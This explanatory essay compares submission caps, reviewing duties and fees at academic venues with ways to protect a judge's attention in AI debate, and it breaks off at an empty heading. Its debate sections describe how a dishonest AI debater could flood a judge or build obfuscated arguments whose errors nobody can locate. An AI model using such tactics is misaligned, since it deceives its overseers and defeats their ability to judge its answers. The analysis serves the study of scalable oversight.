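# Submission caps, reviewing duties and costs on arguers: can they protect a judge's attention in AI debate?

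## Why cheap arguments overload the people who judge them

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to choose what to publish. Authors submit papers, and other researchers, usually unpaid, read them and advise on whether the work is correct and whether it matters. Reviewers have limited time for careful reading, and the system came under strain in the mid-2020s as language models made papers much quicker to write. Academic venues have responded with caps on submissions, duties to review, early rejection and fees.

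AI debate could face a similar strain. In this oversight method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Debaters that generate arguments without effort could overload the judge, much as authors can overload a reviewer, which raises the question of whether the academic rules, or similar ones, would help. In both settings, an arguer is any person or AI system that puts an argument before a judge, and a judge is the human, weaker AI model or program that must decide on the arguments.

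### Effort as an accidental ration

The difficulty of writing papers used to protect reviewers, though nobody intended it to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announces a new limit on submissions to arXiv, describes a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers before AI. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards, and they used to hold back the few people who submitted far faster than usual. Nobody knows where the practical limit is now that people can write papers with AI tools.

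The effort of writing a paper also kept some weak papers from reaching reviewers, because someone who must spend half a year on a project has reason to ask whether it will be accepted. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, relied on authors to make this judgment. In explaining its rules for 2027, STOC notes that researchers in the field typically hold back weaker papers because they know the bar is high, and that it cannot expect the same restraint from authors who don't know the field's standards.

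As an invented example, suppose a paper takes its author 300 hours to write and its reviewers 12 hours in total to review. Each hour of writing then requires about two and a half minutes of reviewing. If a model cuts the writing time to three hours and the reviewers still need 12, each hour of writing requires four hours of reviewing, and a careless author can use up more of other people's time than of their own.

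Papers that take little effort to produce are not necessarily bad. STOC worries partly that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Other papers are what the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, calls "paper-shaped objects" in a post on its 2027 submission policies. People can generate these without being able to verify any of the main claims. Because of both kinds of paper, a competent-looking manuscript is no longer decent evidence that somebody understood the subject and thought the result worth months of work, so reviewers have to establish that by reading.

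### How fast the volume has grown

ICLR received 11,672 submissions for its 2025 conference and 19,814 for 2026, by the unofficial count of Paper Copilot, a site that draws on the conference's public reviewing platform. That is a 70% rise in a year, after 60% the year before. The totals include papers that never reached a decision. For 2026, authors withdrew 5,134 papers and the organisers turned away 907 before full review. The withdrawals probably saved reviewers little time, since Paper Copilot lists review scores for withdrawn papers too, so people had evidently read many of them already. STOC's rounded figures for the two years agree with these, and its figure for ICLR's 2027 total is 60,000.

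Boboris reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. Much of the rise may have come after the winter of 2025–26, since Physics Today put the average for that winter at roughly 24,000 a month. An average and a single September are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. In October 2026, the first month in which arXiv limited each submitter to two papers, the total rose again, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions*, lists 2,980,812 submissions from August 1991 to 12 March 2026, a total that arXiv would match in a little over six years at the September 2026 rate.

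The growth is uneven. The Russian news outlet The Insider (2026) reported that arXiv's artificial-intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with arXiv's total only doubling, because computer science already made up a large part of arXiv in 2024.

AI is only part of the explanation. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research. They attribute the shortage of reviewers partly to the field's mix of newcomers and experts. They argue that a field of stable size should end up with enough qualified reviewers to cover every paper, but that in a very fast-growing field newcomers outnumber experts and may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge what is new.

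The supply of judges has not kept up. September's submissions to arXiv generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one ticket for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's good papers can wait for days or weeks. STOC received roughly 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its programme committee has 99 members, so that is about eight papers per member even if only one member reads each paper. STOC considers 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable estimate for 2027, or 12 to 16 per member, and fears many more without new rules. Submissions to two related theory conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%.

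### Load and capacity

A simple product describes the work that arguers create for judges:

**load = number of arguers × arguments per arguer × checking cost of one argument**

Checking effort is the time or computation needed to find out whether one argument is sound. Reviewing capacity is the number of competent reviews a venue can obtain in one cycle. Multiplying that number by the hours each review takes gives capacity in hours, which can be compared with the load. When load exceeds capacity, papers wait, reviewers skim, or underqualified people do some of the reviews.

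Suppose a conference has 1,000 authors who each send one paper of their own. Every paper needs three four-hour reviews, so each takes 12 hours to check and the total load is 12,000 hours. The conference can obtain 4,000 competent reviews, or 16,000 hours, which leaves 4,000 hours to spare. If AI tools then let each author send two papers, the load becomes 24,000 hours and the conference is 8,000 short. If it spreads its reviewers evenly, each review shrinks from four hours to two hours and forty minutes. If the number of authors also grows by half, the load reaches 36,000 hours, three times the original, although no single factor has more than doubled.

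The remedies act on different terms. Applied to the 24,000-hour case, they would work like this:

- A submission cap limits how many papers one author or account may submit in a given period, and so lowers arguments per arguer. A cap of one paper brings the load back to 12,000 hours.
- Reciprocal reviewing requires those who submit papers to review the papers of others, and so raises capacity. Two reviews from each of the 1,000 authors would supply the missing 8,000 hours, provided that all of them can review competently.
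- Desk rejection, which means rejecting a submission before it goes to full review, lowers the average checking cost. If editors spend half an hour on each of the 2,000 papers and turn away 800, the load falls to 15,400 hours, just within capacity.
- A submission fee, which the venue keeps whatever the outcome, puts some authors off and makes others send less. Here it would have to deter a third of the papers.
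- A bond is a deposit that the arguer gets back unless the judge finds the argument false or frivolous. It also reduces the number of arguments, but it should weigh mostly on people who expect to lose it.

The terms in the product are not independent, which causes much of the difficulty with the remedies. An author who may send only one paper can merge two into a longer one, which halves the arguments per arguer and increases the effort needed to check each one. If an author instead opens a second account under a false identity (called a Sybil in computer science), the arguments per arguer fall but the number of arguers rises, so the product stays the same.

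### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that humans cannot judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to maximise its probability of winning.

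AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical matter. If it holds, a system that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so honesty becomes the winning strategy even where the judge would never have found the lie alone.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers or Hawaii. All the relevant points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If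 both debaters are strong, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about which opening move was better.

Debate is therefore already a way to save a judge's attention, and a counting problem that Irving and colleagues describe shows how much it could save. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many prime numbers lie below roughly a billion. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test a billion of them. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her overall total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat this until a single number remains, after about 30 halvings. The judge then tests that number, and Alice passes the test only if her original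 total was true.

In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (computation that grows manageably with the size of the question) can settle questions in the class P without help, and questions in NP if one advocate supplies evidence. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe is far larger than NP.

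Irving and colleagues describe this as only an analogy. In their small experiment, a classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not fake pixels, but almost any statement in a debate conducted in words might be false.

A debate has only two arguers, which simplifies the load formula. Limiting how many arguments each debater may make, or charging for each one, affects the number of arguments per arguer. Limiting the length of speeches is meant to keep down the time needed to check each argument. Capacity is the time the judge has.

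### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting game works only because Bob always knows which half contains the lie. In *Debate update*, a 2020 post about experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often keep their opponents from knowing where the error was, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in practice. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are bad, and the argument is too large for a naive search to find them. Even the debater who built it doesn't know which steps they are. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being false, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument.

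Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, whose factors nobody has published. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and claims that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which. If it could, it could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until it found the factors, and it isn't able to factor RSA-2048. It therefore has to guess which claim to challenge, and the debate most likely ends up on a range that contains no factor, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

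Barnes and Christiano do not believe this particular case would defeat debate, because the honest side could probably convince the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a factoring claim, so a failure to find errors in the proof counts for more. They worry about less transparent cases, and as far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. To construct one, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process with other sub-claims. After enough repetitions, a debater with a false answer has many false premises that sound reasonable, without ever having needed to learn which premises are false.

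Ruling out all long, intricate arguments would also rule out some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the ends of the branches. That is a demanding standard. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

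The problem extends beyond the protocol they tested. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post, traces it to computations that are short for an AI but too long for it to write down in steps a human can judge. A debate can then explore only a limited path through the long version, and the natural ways of doing so run into obfuscated arguments.

A debater floods a judge by presenting more arguments than the judge has time to check, even if the judge could check any one of them alone. Flooding raises the number of arguments in the load formula, whereas obfuscation raises the time needed to check a single argument. A judge who has one hour and needs two minutes per claim can check 30 claims, which leaves 70 unchecked in a flood of 100. If the debater instead presents one argument of 1,000 steps with a single error, checking 30 steps gives the judge a 3% chance of finding it.

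If an honest opponent knows which of the 100 claims in the flood are false, it can point the judge to the worst one, and two minutes of checking may be enough to discredit the debater who made it. The opponent can't point to a flawed step in the obfuscated argument, so the judge has to check all 1,000 steps, which takes about 33 hours.

Academic reviewers face milder forms of both. Gault's list of submissions that burden arXiv's moderators includes "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Salami slicing increases the number of papers, and density makes each one slower to read. A dense paper is rarely obfuscated in Barnes and Christiano's sense, because a patient expert can usually find the mistake. But ICLR's organisers concede that verifying correctness can take "a huge amount of work".

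## Limits on submissions per author

Conferences began limiting the number of papers per author well before language models could write papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) lists the caps that the main AI conferences had adopted by 2025. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) allowed ten papers per author in 2018, six in 2020 and eight in 2021. The data-mining conference KDD set a cap of seven in 2024, and CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, set one of 25 in 2025. ICLR had no cap in 2025 but introduced one for its 2027 conference.

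A cap takes little effort to apply, because nobody has to read a paper to count it. But most papers in these fields have several authors, so a venue must decide which authors' caps each paper counts toward, and that decision causes much of the trouble with caps.

### What each venue counts

CVPR and ICLR count each paper toward the limit of every author, so a paper counts as much against a professor listed last as against the student who wrote it. For 2027, both conferences also set a much tighter limit for newcomers by allowing each author at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal.

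The two lists differ. ICLR's includes the main language-processing conferences and CVPR's includes the graphics conference SIGGRAPH, so the same researcher can be qualified at one venue and a newcomer at the other. CVPR considers only the publications in an author's profile on OpenReview, the platform both conferences use to manage submissions. An experienced researcher who forgets to update the profile therefore counts as a newcomer.

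arXiv charges only the person who uploads the paper. The Insider reported that papers still count towards the monthly limit if moderators decline them, because moderators spend time on everything that arrives. Papers held over in moderation from one month do not reduce the next month's allowance, although since 2024 nobody may have more than three papers waiting at once.

JPART, a public-administration journal, lets an author submit up to three manuscripts in a calendar year, but allows the third only if at least one of the first two went out for review. This gives authors a reason to submit their best work first, which a flat cap does only for authors who have more papers than the cap allows.

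TMLR, a machine-learning journal, announced annual quotas per author in June 2026, citing rapid growth in submissions. Some funders also limit grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health accepts at most six a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project.

| Venue | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers, and one with no qualified reviewer | Every author's | Programme chairs desk-reject it |
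| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, and one with no qualified reviewer | Every author's | Organisers desk-reject papers at random until every author is within the limits |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Every author's | Its explanation of the policy sets out no procedure |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two papers a month | The uploader's only | The uploader waits for the next month |
| JPART | Three manuscripts a year, the third on a condition | The submitting author's | The author waits for the next year |

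Counting each paper only against its uploader's cap lets people submit more by working in groups. On arXiv, six collaborators who take turns uploading can post twelve papers a month with all six names on every paper. Counting each paper against every author prevents this, but a paper can then be blocked because one of its authors has already reached the cap. Counting it only against the first author would stop professors' other papers from blocking their students' work, but collaborators could take turns being first author.

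### How a professor's papers can cost a student theirs

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, describe a professor who submits 26 papers to a conference with a cap of 25 per author. The last is also a student's only paper. Under the rule they attribute to CVPR 2025 and several other conferences, the organisers go through the papers in order of submission and reject any with an author who has already reached the cap. The organisers therefore accept the professor's first 25 papers for review and reject the one shared with the student.

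The student loses their only submission, which they may have needed to apply for a graduate programme or finish a thesis, while the professor loses one paper and still has 25 others. The conference could have enforced the same cap without affecting the student by rejecting any one of those 25 instead.

To compare such outcomes, Cao and colleagues give each author a cost, which is the share of that author's papers that the conference rejects. They then define two measures of fairness, and a lower number is better on both. The published version of the paper calls them worst-case fairness and average fairness:

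- Worst-case fairness is the highest cost that any single author bears.
- Average fairness is the mean cost across all authors.

If the conference rejects the student's paper, the professor's cost is 1/26 and the student's is 1, so the worst case is 1 and the average is about 0.52. If it rejects one of the professor's other papers instead, the professor's cost is still 1/26 but the student's is zero, so the worst case falls to about 0.04 and the average to about 0.02.

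Choosing at random among the professor's papers comes close to the better outcome on average, but one time in 26 it still rejects the student's paper. ICLR rejects excess papers at random, so under its cap of 20, a student in this position whose professor has 21 papers would have a one in 21 chance of losing their paper. ICLR also flags excess papers while authors are still submitting abstracts. Full papers are due five days after abstracts, which gives the professor some time to withdraw one. Random rejection also means that a busy professor's co-authors don't have to race to submit first, as they would if papers were rejected by order of submission.

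Ideally, an author over the cap would lose only the excess, and everyone else would keep all their papers. Cao and colleagues prove that no procedure can always achieve this once three or more authors are involved. Suppose, for example, that the cap is one paper per author, and each pair among Ann, Ben and Chloe writes one paper together. Each author then has two papers and should end up with one. If the conference keeps one paper, the person who didn't work on it has none. If it keeps two, the person who worked on both is over the cap.

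Some authors will lose more than they should, so the conference can only try to limit the damage. Cao and colleagues prove that finding the best choice on the worst-case measure is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee an exact answer in reasonable time for a large conference. For the average measure, they propose linear programming, a standard, fast technique for maximising a total subject to limits. A linear program may give fractional answers, such as "keep half of this paper", but they claim that its best answer is also the best when each paper must be kept or rejected whole.

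That claim fails for Ann, Ben and Chloe. The linear program keeps half of each paper, one and a half in total, which puts every author exactly at the cap. A real conference can keep only one whole paper. Linear programming is therefore a useful starting point for average fairness, but a conference must then turn the fractions into decisions, which can lose some of the benefit. Li and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the fairness paper, acknowledge in a separate study that such programs rarely produce whole-number answers.

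### How many papers a cap removes

Cao and colleagues tested their method only on small invented cases. Conferences with caps did not publish their rejected papers, and ICLR, which published its submissions, had no cap at the time. Li and colleagues therefore simulated how various caps would have affected ICLR submissions, using 11 years of records from between 2013 and 2025. The records cover 67 papers in 2013 and 11,672 in 2025.

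Li and colleagues' method tries to keep as many papers as possible without putting any author over the cap. It first solves the linear program, which can give papers fractional values. It then keeps the paper with the largest fraction. If that puts any author over the cap, it drops enough of that author's undecided papers to bring them back within it. It repeats this step until no fractions remain. Li and colleagues compared the result with rejecting papers in order of submission.

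They report that their method reduces rejections by "up to 19.23%". That figure comes from ICLR 2024 with a cap of 22, where rejections fall from 26 to 21. The saving is five papers out of 7,404. The savings at ICLR 2025 are larger in number, and the same simulation shows how much work each cap would have taken off reviewers:

| Cap per author | Papers rejected in order of submission | Share of all 11,672 papers | Papers rejected by the method of Li and colleagues |
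|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47 | 0.4% | 43 |
| 20 | 126 | 1.1% | 111 |
| 10 | 889 | 7.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 2,377 | 20.4% | 2,100 |
| 1 | 7,274 | 62.3% | 6,890 |

The caps that CVPR and ICLR chose for 2027 would have removed about 1% of papers or fewer from ICLR 2025. Such caps are too high to affect most authors. Li and colleagues counted an average of 1.6 papers per author that year, and a maximum of 42. STOC's cap of five would have removed a fifth of the ICLR papers. STOC may not see the same reduction, though, because authors in theoretical computer science may write fewer papers each.

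These figures describe only the mechanical effect of a cap on papers that people wrote without expecting one. Authors who know about a cap in advance can hold back their weakest papers, merge papers, or take a name off a paper.

Li and colleagues' method also makes more work for reviewers, which the study doesn't count. Somebody has to review every paper the method saves from rejection. With a cap of ten at ICLR 2025, it would have sent 116 more papers to review than the cruder rule. That may be worth it for the submitting authors, but if the cap is meant to save reviewers' time, the cruder rule saves more of it.

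Keeping as many papers as possible can also conflict with protecting students. Suppose two professors each have 26 papers under a cap of 25, and the one paper they share is a student's only submission. Rejecting that paper brings both professors within the cap, so a method that maximises the number of papers will reject it. Average fairness favours rejecting one other paper from each professor, which removes two papers instead of one but keeps the student's. A conference has to choose between these aims before it can choose an algorithm.

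### Why the total can keep growing

A cap limits the total only in combination with the number of authors:

**largest possible total = cap × number of authors ÷ average number of authors per paper**

ICLR 2025 had 38,495 authors and an average of 5.3 authors per paper. A cap of 20 papers per author would therefore have allowed about 145,000 papers, roughly twelve times as many as the conference received. Each new author would raise that limit further.

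Most of the growth in submissions at ICLR has come from new authors. Li and colleagues' data show that the number of authors rose by 65% from 2024 to 2025, while the average number of papers per author rose by only about 5%, from 1.54 to 1.61. A cap on papers per author would therefore have restricted a number that was barely growing. Boboris writes that submissions per author are now rising sharply at open repositories. If that is also true of conferences, caps could reduce the load more than they would have in 2025.

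The 2027 conference is the first test of ICLR's limits. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, so the 20-paper cap could directly affect very few people. STOC says ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

STOC does not specify whether the 60,000 refers to abstracts or complete papers, and neither ICLR's explanation of its policies nor its author guidelines give a total. The difference could be large, because some authors register an abstract and never finish the paper. ICLR also removes placeholder abstracts, and it rejects papers over the limits only after the full-paper deadline, so the 60,000 may include many that never reach a reviewer. STOC's figures for the two earlier years match counts of submitted papers, so the comparison exaggerates the growth if the latest figure counts abstracts. Still, ICLR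 2027 would shrink to the size of ICLR 2026 only if two-thirds of the 60,000 disappeared.

The one-paper limit for newcomers affects more people than the 20-paper cap. ICLR found that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers and organisers. It desk-rejected a quarter of these papers. Those that went to full review included some excellent work, but their acceptance rate was about half that of papers with an author on the list. About 40% of the papers with no author on the list had authors who submitted several such papers.

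Those figures suggest that the newcomer rule would have removed at most roughly 8% of all submissions in 2026 (40% of 20%), or about 1,600 papers. The true number would have been lower, since each newcomer may keep one paper. Some of the authors were also probably qualified to review but didn't serve that year, and the rule would not have restricted them. ICLR expected the share of papers without a reviewer to be much higher in 2027, so the rule may remove more now. But it has the same weakness as the larger cap, because each additional newcomer brings an additional allowance, so 10,000 people could each submit one paper written by a language model and all of them would comply.

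A venue that needs to bound its total submissions has to limit that total directly. TMLR planned to do this when it opened in 2022. It had more than 1,500 reviewers and strict quotas on how many papers each could receive, so it could handle 150 submissions a month. If more arrived, it planned to stop taking submissions for a while.

### Borrowed names and false identities

Authors can comply with a cap without submitting fewer papers. A professor with 30 papers can take their name off ten of them before the abstract deadline. The professor loses credit for those ten, but if the remaining authors are within their own limits, reviewers still receive all 30.

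The newcomer rule gives newcomers a reason to add qualified researchers as authors. A newcomer with five papers may submit only one, but can submit all five if a qualified researcher agrees to be listed as an author on the other four. ICLR concedes that its rule gives qualified reviewers an incentive to "peddle" gift authorships, meaning authorship of work to which they did not contribute. It says it is watching for such arrangements and asks people to report them.

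The 20-paper cap partly responds to this problem, since one willing researcher could otherwise sponsor any number of newcomers' papers. A researcher who sponsors the maximum of 20 would also owe the conference at least six reviews under its rules for prolific authors. The cap makes it harder to sell authorship on a large scale, but 500 sponsors could still sponsor 10,000 papers. Organisers can see who is listed as an author but have no direct way to see who did the work.

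Someone who invents false identities can get around the limit without a willing colleague. ICLR requires every author to have an OpenReview profile. OpenReview activates a profile automatically if its owner has an institutional email address, and otherwise holds it for moderation for up to two weeks. These checks make it harder to invent an author, especially a qualified one, who would need a convincing publication record that a newcomer would not. Somebody who gets twenty newcomer profiles through the checks can submit twenty papers while keeping each identity within the limit of one.

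Using real people is even easier. A friend who agrees to appear as the sole author of a generated paper passes every identity check. ICLR tries to discourage this by publishing authors' names after review, even on rejected papers. STOC goes further by showing reviewers the authors' names from the start and asking for a video in which at least one author explains the work. These measures make it more embarrassing to lend a name to a bad paper, but they depend on people having reputations to protect. An AI debater may have no such reputation, and a developer can copy it almost for free, so a limit per identity would be weaker in AI debate.

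ICLR's explanation includes no figures on gift authorship or false identities. Authors have clear incentives to use both, but it is unknown how many do.

### What the caps were meant to do

ICLR says its 20-paper cap is mainly meant to stop people from spamming the conference with very large numbers of poor papers and from using co-authorship to evade the newcomer rule on a large scale. The organisers can therefore reasonably object to judging the cap by total submissions. They do not regard 20 papers as a sensible number for anyone to submit. They say they could have defended a much lower cap, but worried about junior researchers in large groups, who can't always decide whether their professor's name goes on a paper.

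The cap is useful for this narrower aim. In the earlier example each paper took reviewers 12 hours, so a cap of 20 papers limits one identity to 240 hours of reviewing time, where before there was no limit. The cap also seems to do little harm to honest authors. No author had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026, and many of those who submitted more than 20 had acceptance rates well below the conference average. Random rejection could still remove one of their good papers and leave a bad one, so prolific groups have a reason to choose which papers to submit themselves before the deadline.

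However, the reply doesn't address every reason ICLR has given for its limits. In its author guidelines, ICLR justifies both limits by the rapid growth in submissions and the strain on reviewers. CVPR gives nearly the same reason, and STOC presents its cap of five as a way to help control volume. If these venues want to reduce the load on reviewers, the total number of submissions is relevant.

But we can't tell from the total alone whether a cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. With no caps, ICLR might have received 61,000 submissions for 2027, or 90,000. The total doesn't include any 21st paper, or second newcomer paper, that authors decided not to send. Tools for writing papers also improved over the same year, so a comparison with 2026 mixes the effects of the caps and the better tools.

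arXiv's experience has the same gap. Submissions still rose by about 4% in the first month of the two-paper limit. That is evidence against a large immediate fall, though without the limit the rise might have been steeper. It is also only one month, and Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

Better evidence could come from ICLR, which makes its reviewing data public and plans to share the outcomes of its new policies with other conferences. Unusually many authors with exactly 20 papers would suggest that the cap had made people hold papers back or remove names. If many more newcomers' papers had one qualified co-author from outside the newcomers' usual circle, that would suggest gift authorship. Researchers could also check whether papers over ICLR's cap went to CVPR, whose abstract deadline came two months later, since a paper that moves to another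 conference still needs reviewers. None of this would fully replace a controlled comparison, in which a venue applied its cap to some authors and not to others. ICLR, CVPR, STOC and arXiv all applied their caps to everyone at once.

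## Requiring authors to review, and admitting only what can be reviewed

A cap lets total submissions grow with the number of authors, but if authors must also review, each new author brings some reviewing time. This reciprocal reviewing can keep pace with any number of submissions if the average paper brings in as many competent reviews as it uses. The rules at two large machine-learning conferences in 2026 did not guarantee this. In September 2026 the main society for research on language processing went further and decided to review only as many papers as its reviewers could handle.

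### Paying for reviews with reviews

Fox and Petchey (2010), in *Pubcreds*, described peer review as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource. Authors have every reason to submit papers and little reason to review other people's. Fox and Petchey warned that "cheats", who submit papers without doing a proportionate amount of reviewing, increasingly dominated the system.

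The Scholarly Kitchen's *Privatizing Peer Review* (2010) describes a proposal for a central "PubCred Bank" with its own symbolic currency. Researchers would earn credits by reviewing and spend them by submitting. Suppose a review earns one credit and submitting a paper that needs three reviewers requires three. Someone who submits four papers a year must then write 12 reviews, the same number those papers need. New researchers would start with no credits, so the bank would have to lend them some. It would also have to decide whether a careless review earns as much as a careful one.

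The proposal "never got off the ground", according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Revisiting the Problems with Credit for Peer Review* (2020). A later scheme called Academic Karma had handled only 39 reviews when its organisers described their hopes for 2015 to the Software Sustainability Institute. Both may have struggled partly because a shared currency is worth little until many journals accept it. A large conference doesn't have this problem, because it can require everyone who wants to publish there to review.

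The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari had proposed a more self-contained exchange in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009). Observatories receive far more requests for observing time than they can grant, and committees of astronomers traditionally read them all. Under the Merrifield and Saari scheme, the applicants do the reading:

1. Everyone who applies agrees to rank a small set of other people's proposals.
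2. The observatory merges these short rankings into one overall list.
3. It compares each applicant's ranking with the overall list. If the two agree closely, the applicant's own proposal moves up a little, and if they disagree, it moves down.

Reviewing capacity grows in proportion to the number of applicants. If each applicant ranks six proposals, every proposal can have six readers, whether there are 100 applicants or 1,000.

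The adjustment in the last step gives people a reason to read carefully. Suppose Ann must rank five proposals, and most other readers think A is the best and E the worst. If she skims and guesses, her order will match the overall list only by luck. If she puts A last because it competes with her own proposal, her order will also differ from the list. In either case, her own proposal is likely to rank lower as a result.

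However, the scheme rewards agreement, which is only a proxy for being right. A reader who finds a serious flaw that everyone else missed may be penalised for ranking that proposal lower than they did. Another reader can do well without reading much by correctly guessing that others will favour a famous group. The bonus therefore works best when careful readers tend to agree, and worst when an error is hard to find.

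### Who had to review at ICLR and ICML in 2026

ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) both impose one duty for each paper and another on authors who submit several. The table gives their 2026 rules, taken from ICLR's author guide and ICML's call for papers and reviewing FAQ. Area chairs oversee the reviewers for a group of papers.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
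| Duty for each paper | One qualified author registers to review at least 3 papers | One qualified author agrees to review, with a target of 5 to 6 papers |
| Duty for prolific authors | Anyone with 3 or more papers reviews at least 6 | Anyone with 4 or more papers reviews |
| Papers that one reviewer can cover | No stated limit | 2 |
| Who is qualified | Authors with an accepted paper at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or an equivalent journal | Researchers at the level of a second-year graduate student or above, who were a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers |
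| Exempt papers | Those with no qualified author | Those with no qualified author, or whose qualified authors all cover two papers already or hold other roles |
| Exempt people | Area chairs and organisers | Area chairs and organisers |

At ICLR, the organisers asked authors to register as reviewers after the abstract deadline, and a paper that needed a registered reviewer and had none faced desk rejection. In practice, the rule gave the organisers a pool of reviewers to choose from. They did not call on everyone who registered, and some prolific authors' invitations expired before they accepted. Neither group's papers were at risk of desk rejection as a result.

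ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for 19,525 valid submissions, or about 3.9 reviews per paper and 4.2 per reviewer. An author with three papers had to write at least six reviews, while those papers received about 12. The minimum was still six for an author with 20 papers, which would receive about 78. Co-authors and volunteers had to write the rest.

ICML's limit of two papers per designated reviewer closes part of this gap. According to ICML's instructions for area chairs, each paper should have four reviewers. A designated reviewer who reviews five or six other papers therefore provides one or two more reviews than one submission needs, but two or three fewer than two submissions need.

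The exemptions make the gap larger. A professor might have ten papers, each written with a different student who isn't yet qualified to review. The professor can cover two of them, and the other eight are exempt because the professor, their only qualified author, has reached the limit. The ten papers need 40 reviews, but their authors supply only five or six. ICML's organisers could respond to a shortage by extending the prolific authors' duty to people with three papers, or by relaxing the reviewer qualifications, but they had no rule that delayed or removed exempt papers.

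### What happens to people who don't do the work

ICLR's author guide warned authors with three or more papers that they could lose their submissions if they did not finish their reviews before the author response period. Under ICML's broader penalty, set out in its *Peer-review Ethics*, any reviewer or area chair who neglected their duties could lose every submission they co-wrote, whatever its merit. Neglect included missed deadlines, slow communication, poor reviews and breaking the rules on AI use. ICML did not punish honest mistakes, such as nominating a reviewer who turned out to be unqualified.

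In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues justify the duty to review as giving back for a service that authors receive. They also offered free conference registration to the top quarter of reviewers. The penalty for neglecting reviews has the same defect as a badly enforced cap, because a student can lose a paper over reviews that a co-author neglected. But it does give co-authors a reason to press a colleague who is late.

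NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tried a milder penalty on its area chairs. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs and their co-authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until the area chair finishes the assigned work, or until two days before the response period ends. A late area chair therefore has less time to answer criticism but does not automatically lose the paper, though the pilot still allows desk rejection and bans. The delay gives little incentive to an area chair who does not plan to respond to the reviews.

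ICLR also removes people from the reviewing pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their reviews as poor. That protects authors from bad reviewers, but removal could be a relief to someone who never wanted to review. It works as a penalty only if the person's own papers then become harder to submit.

### ACL's limit on what it will review

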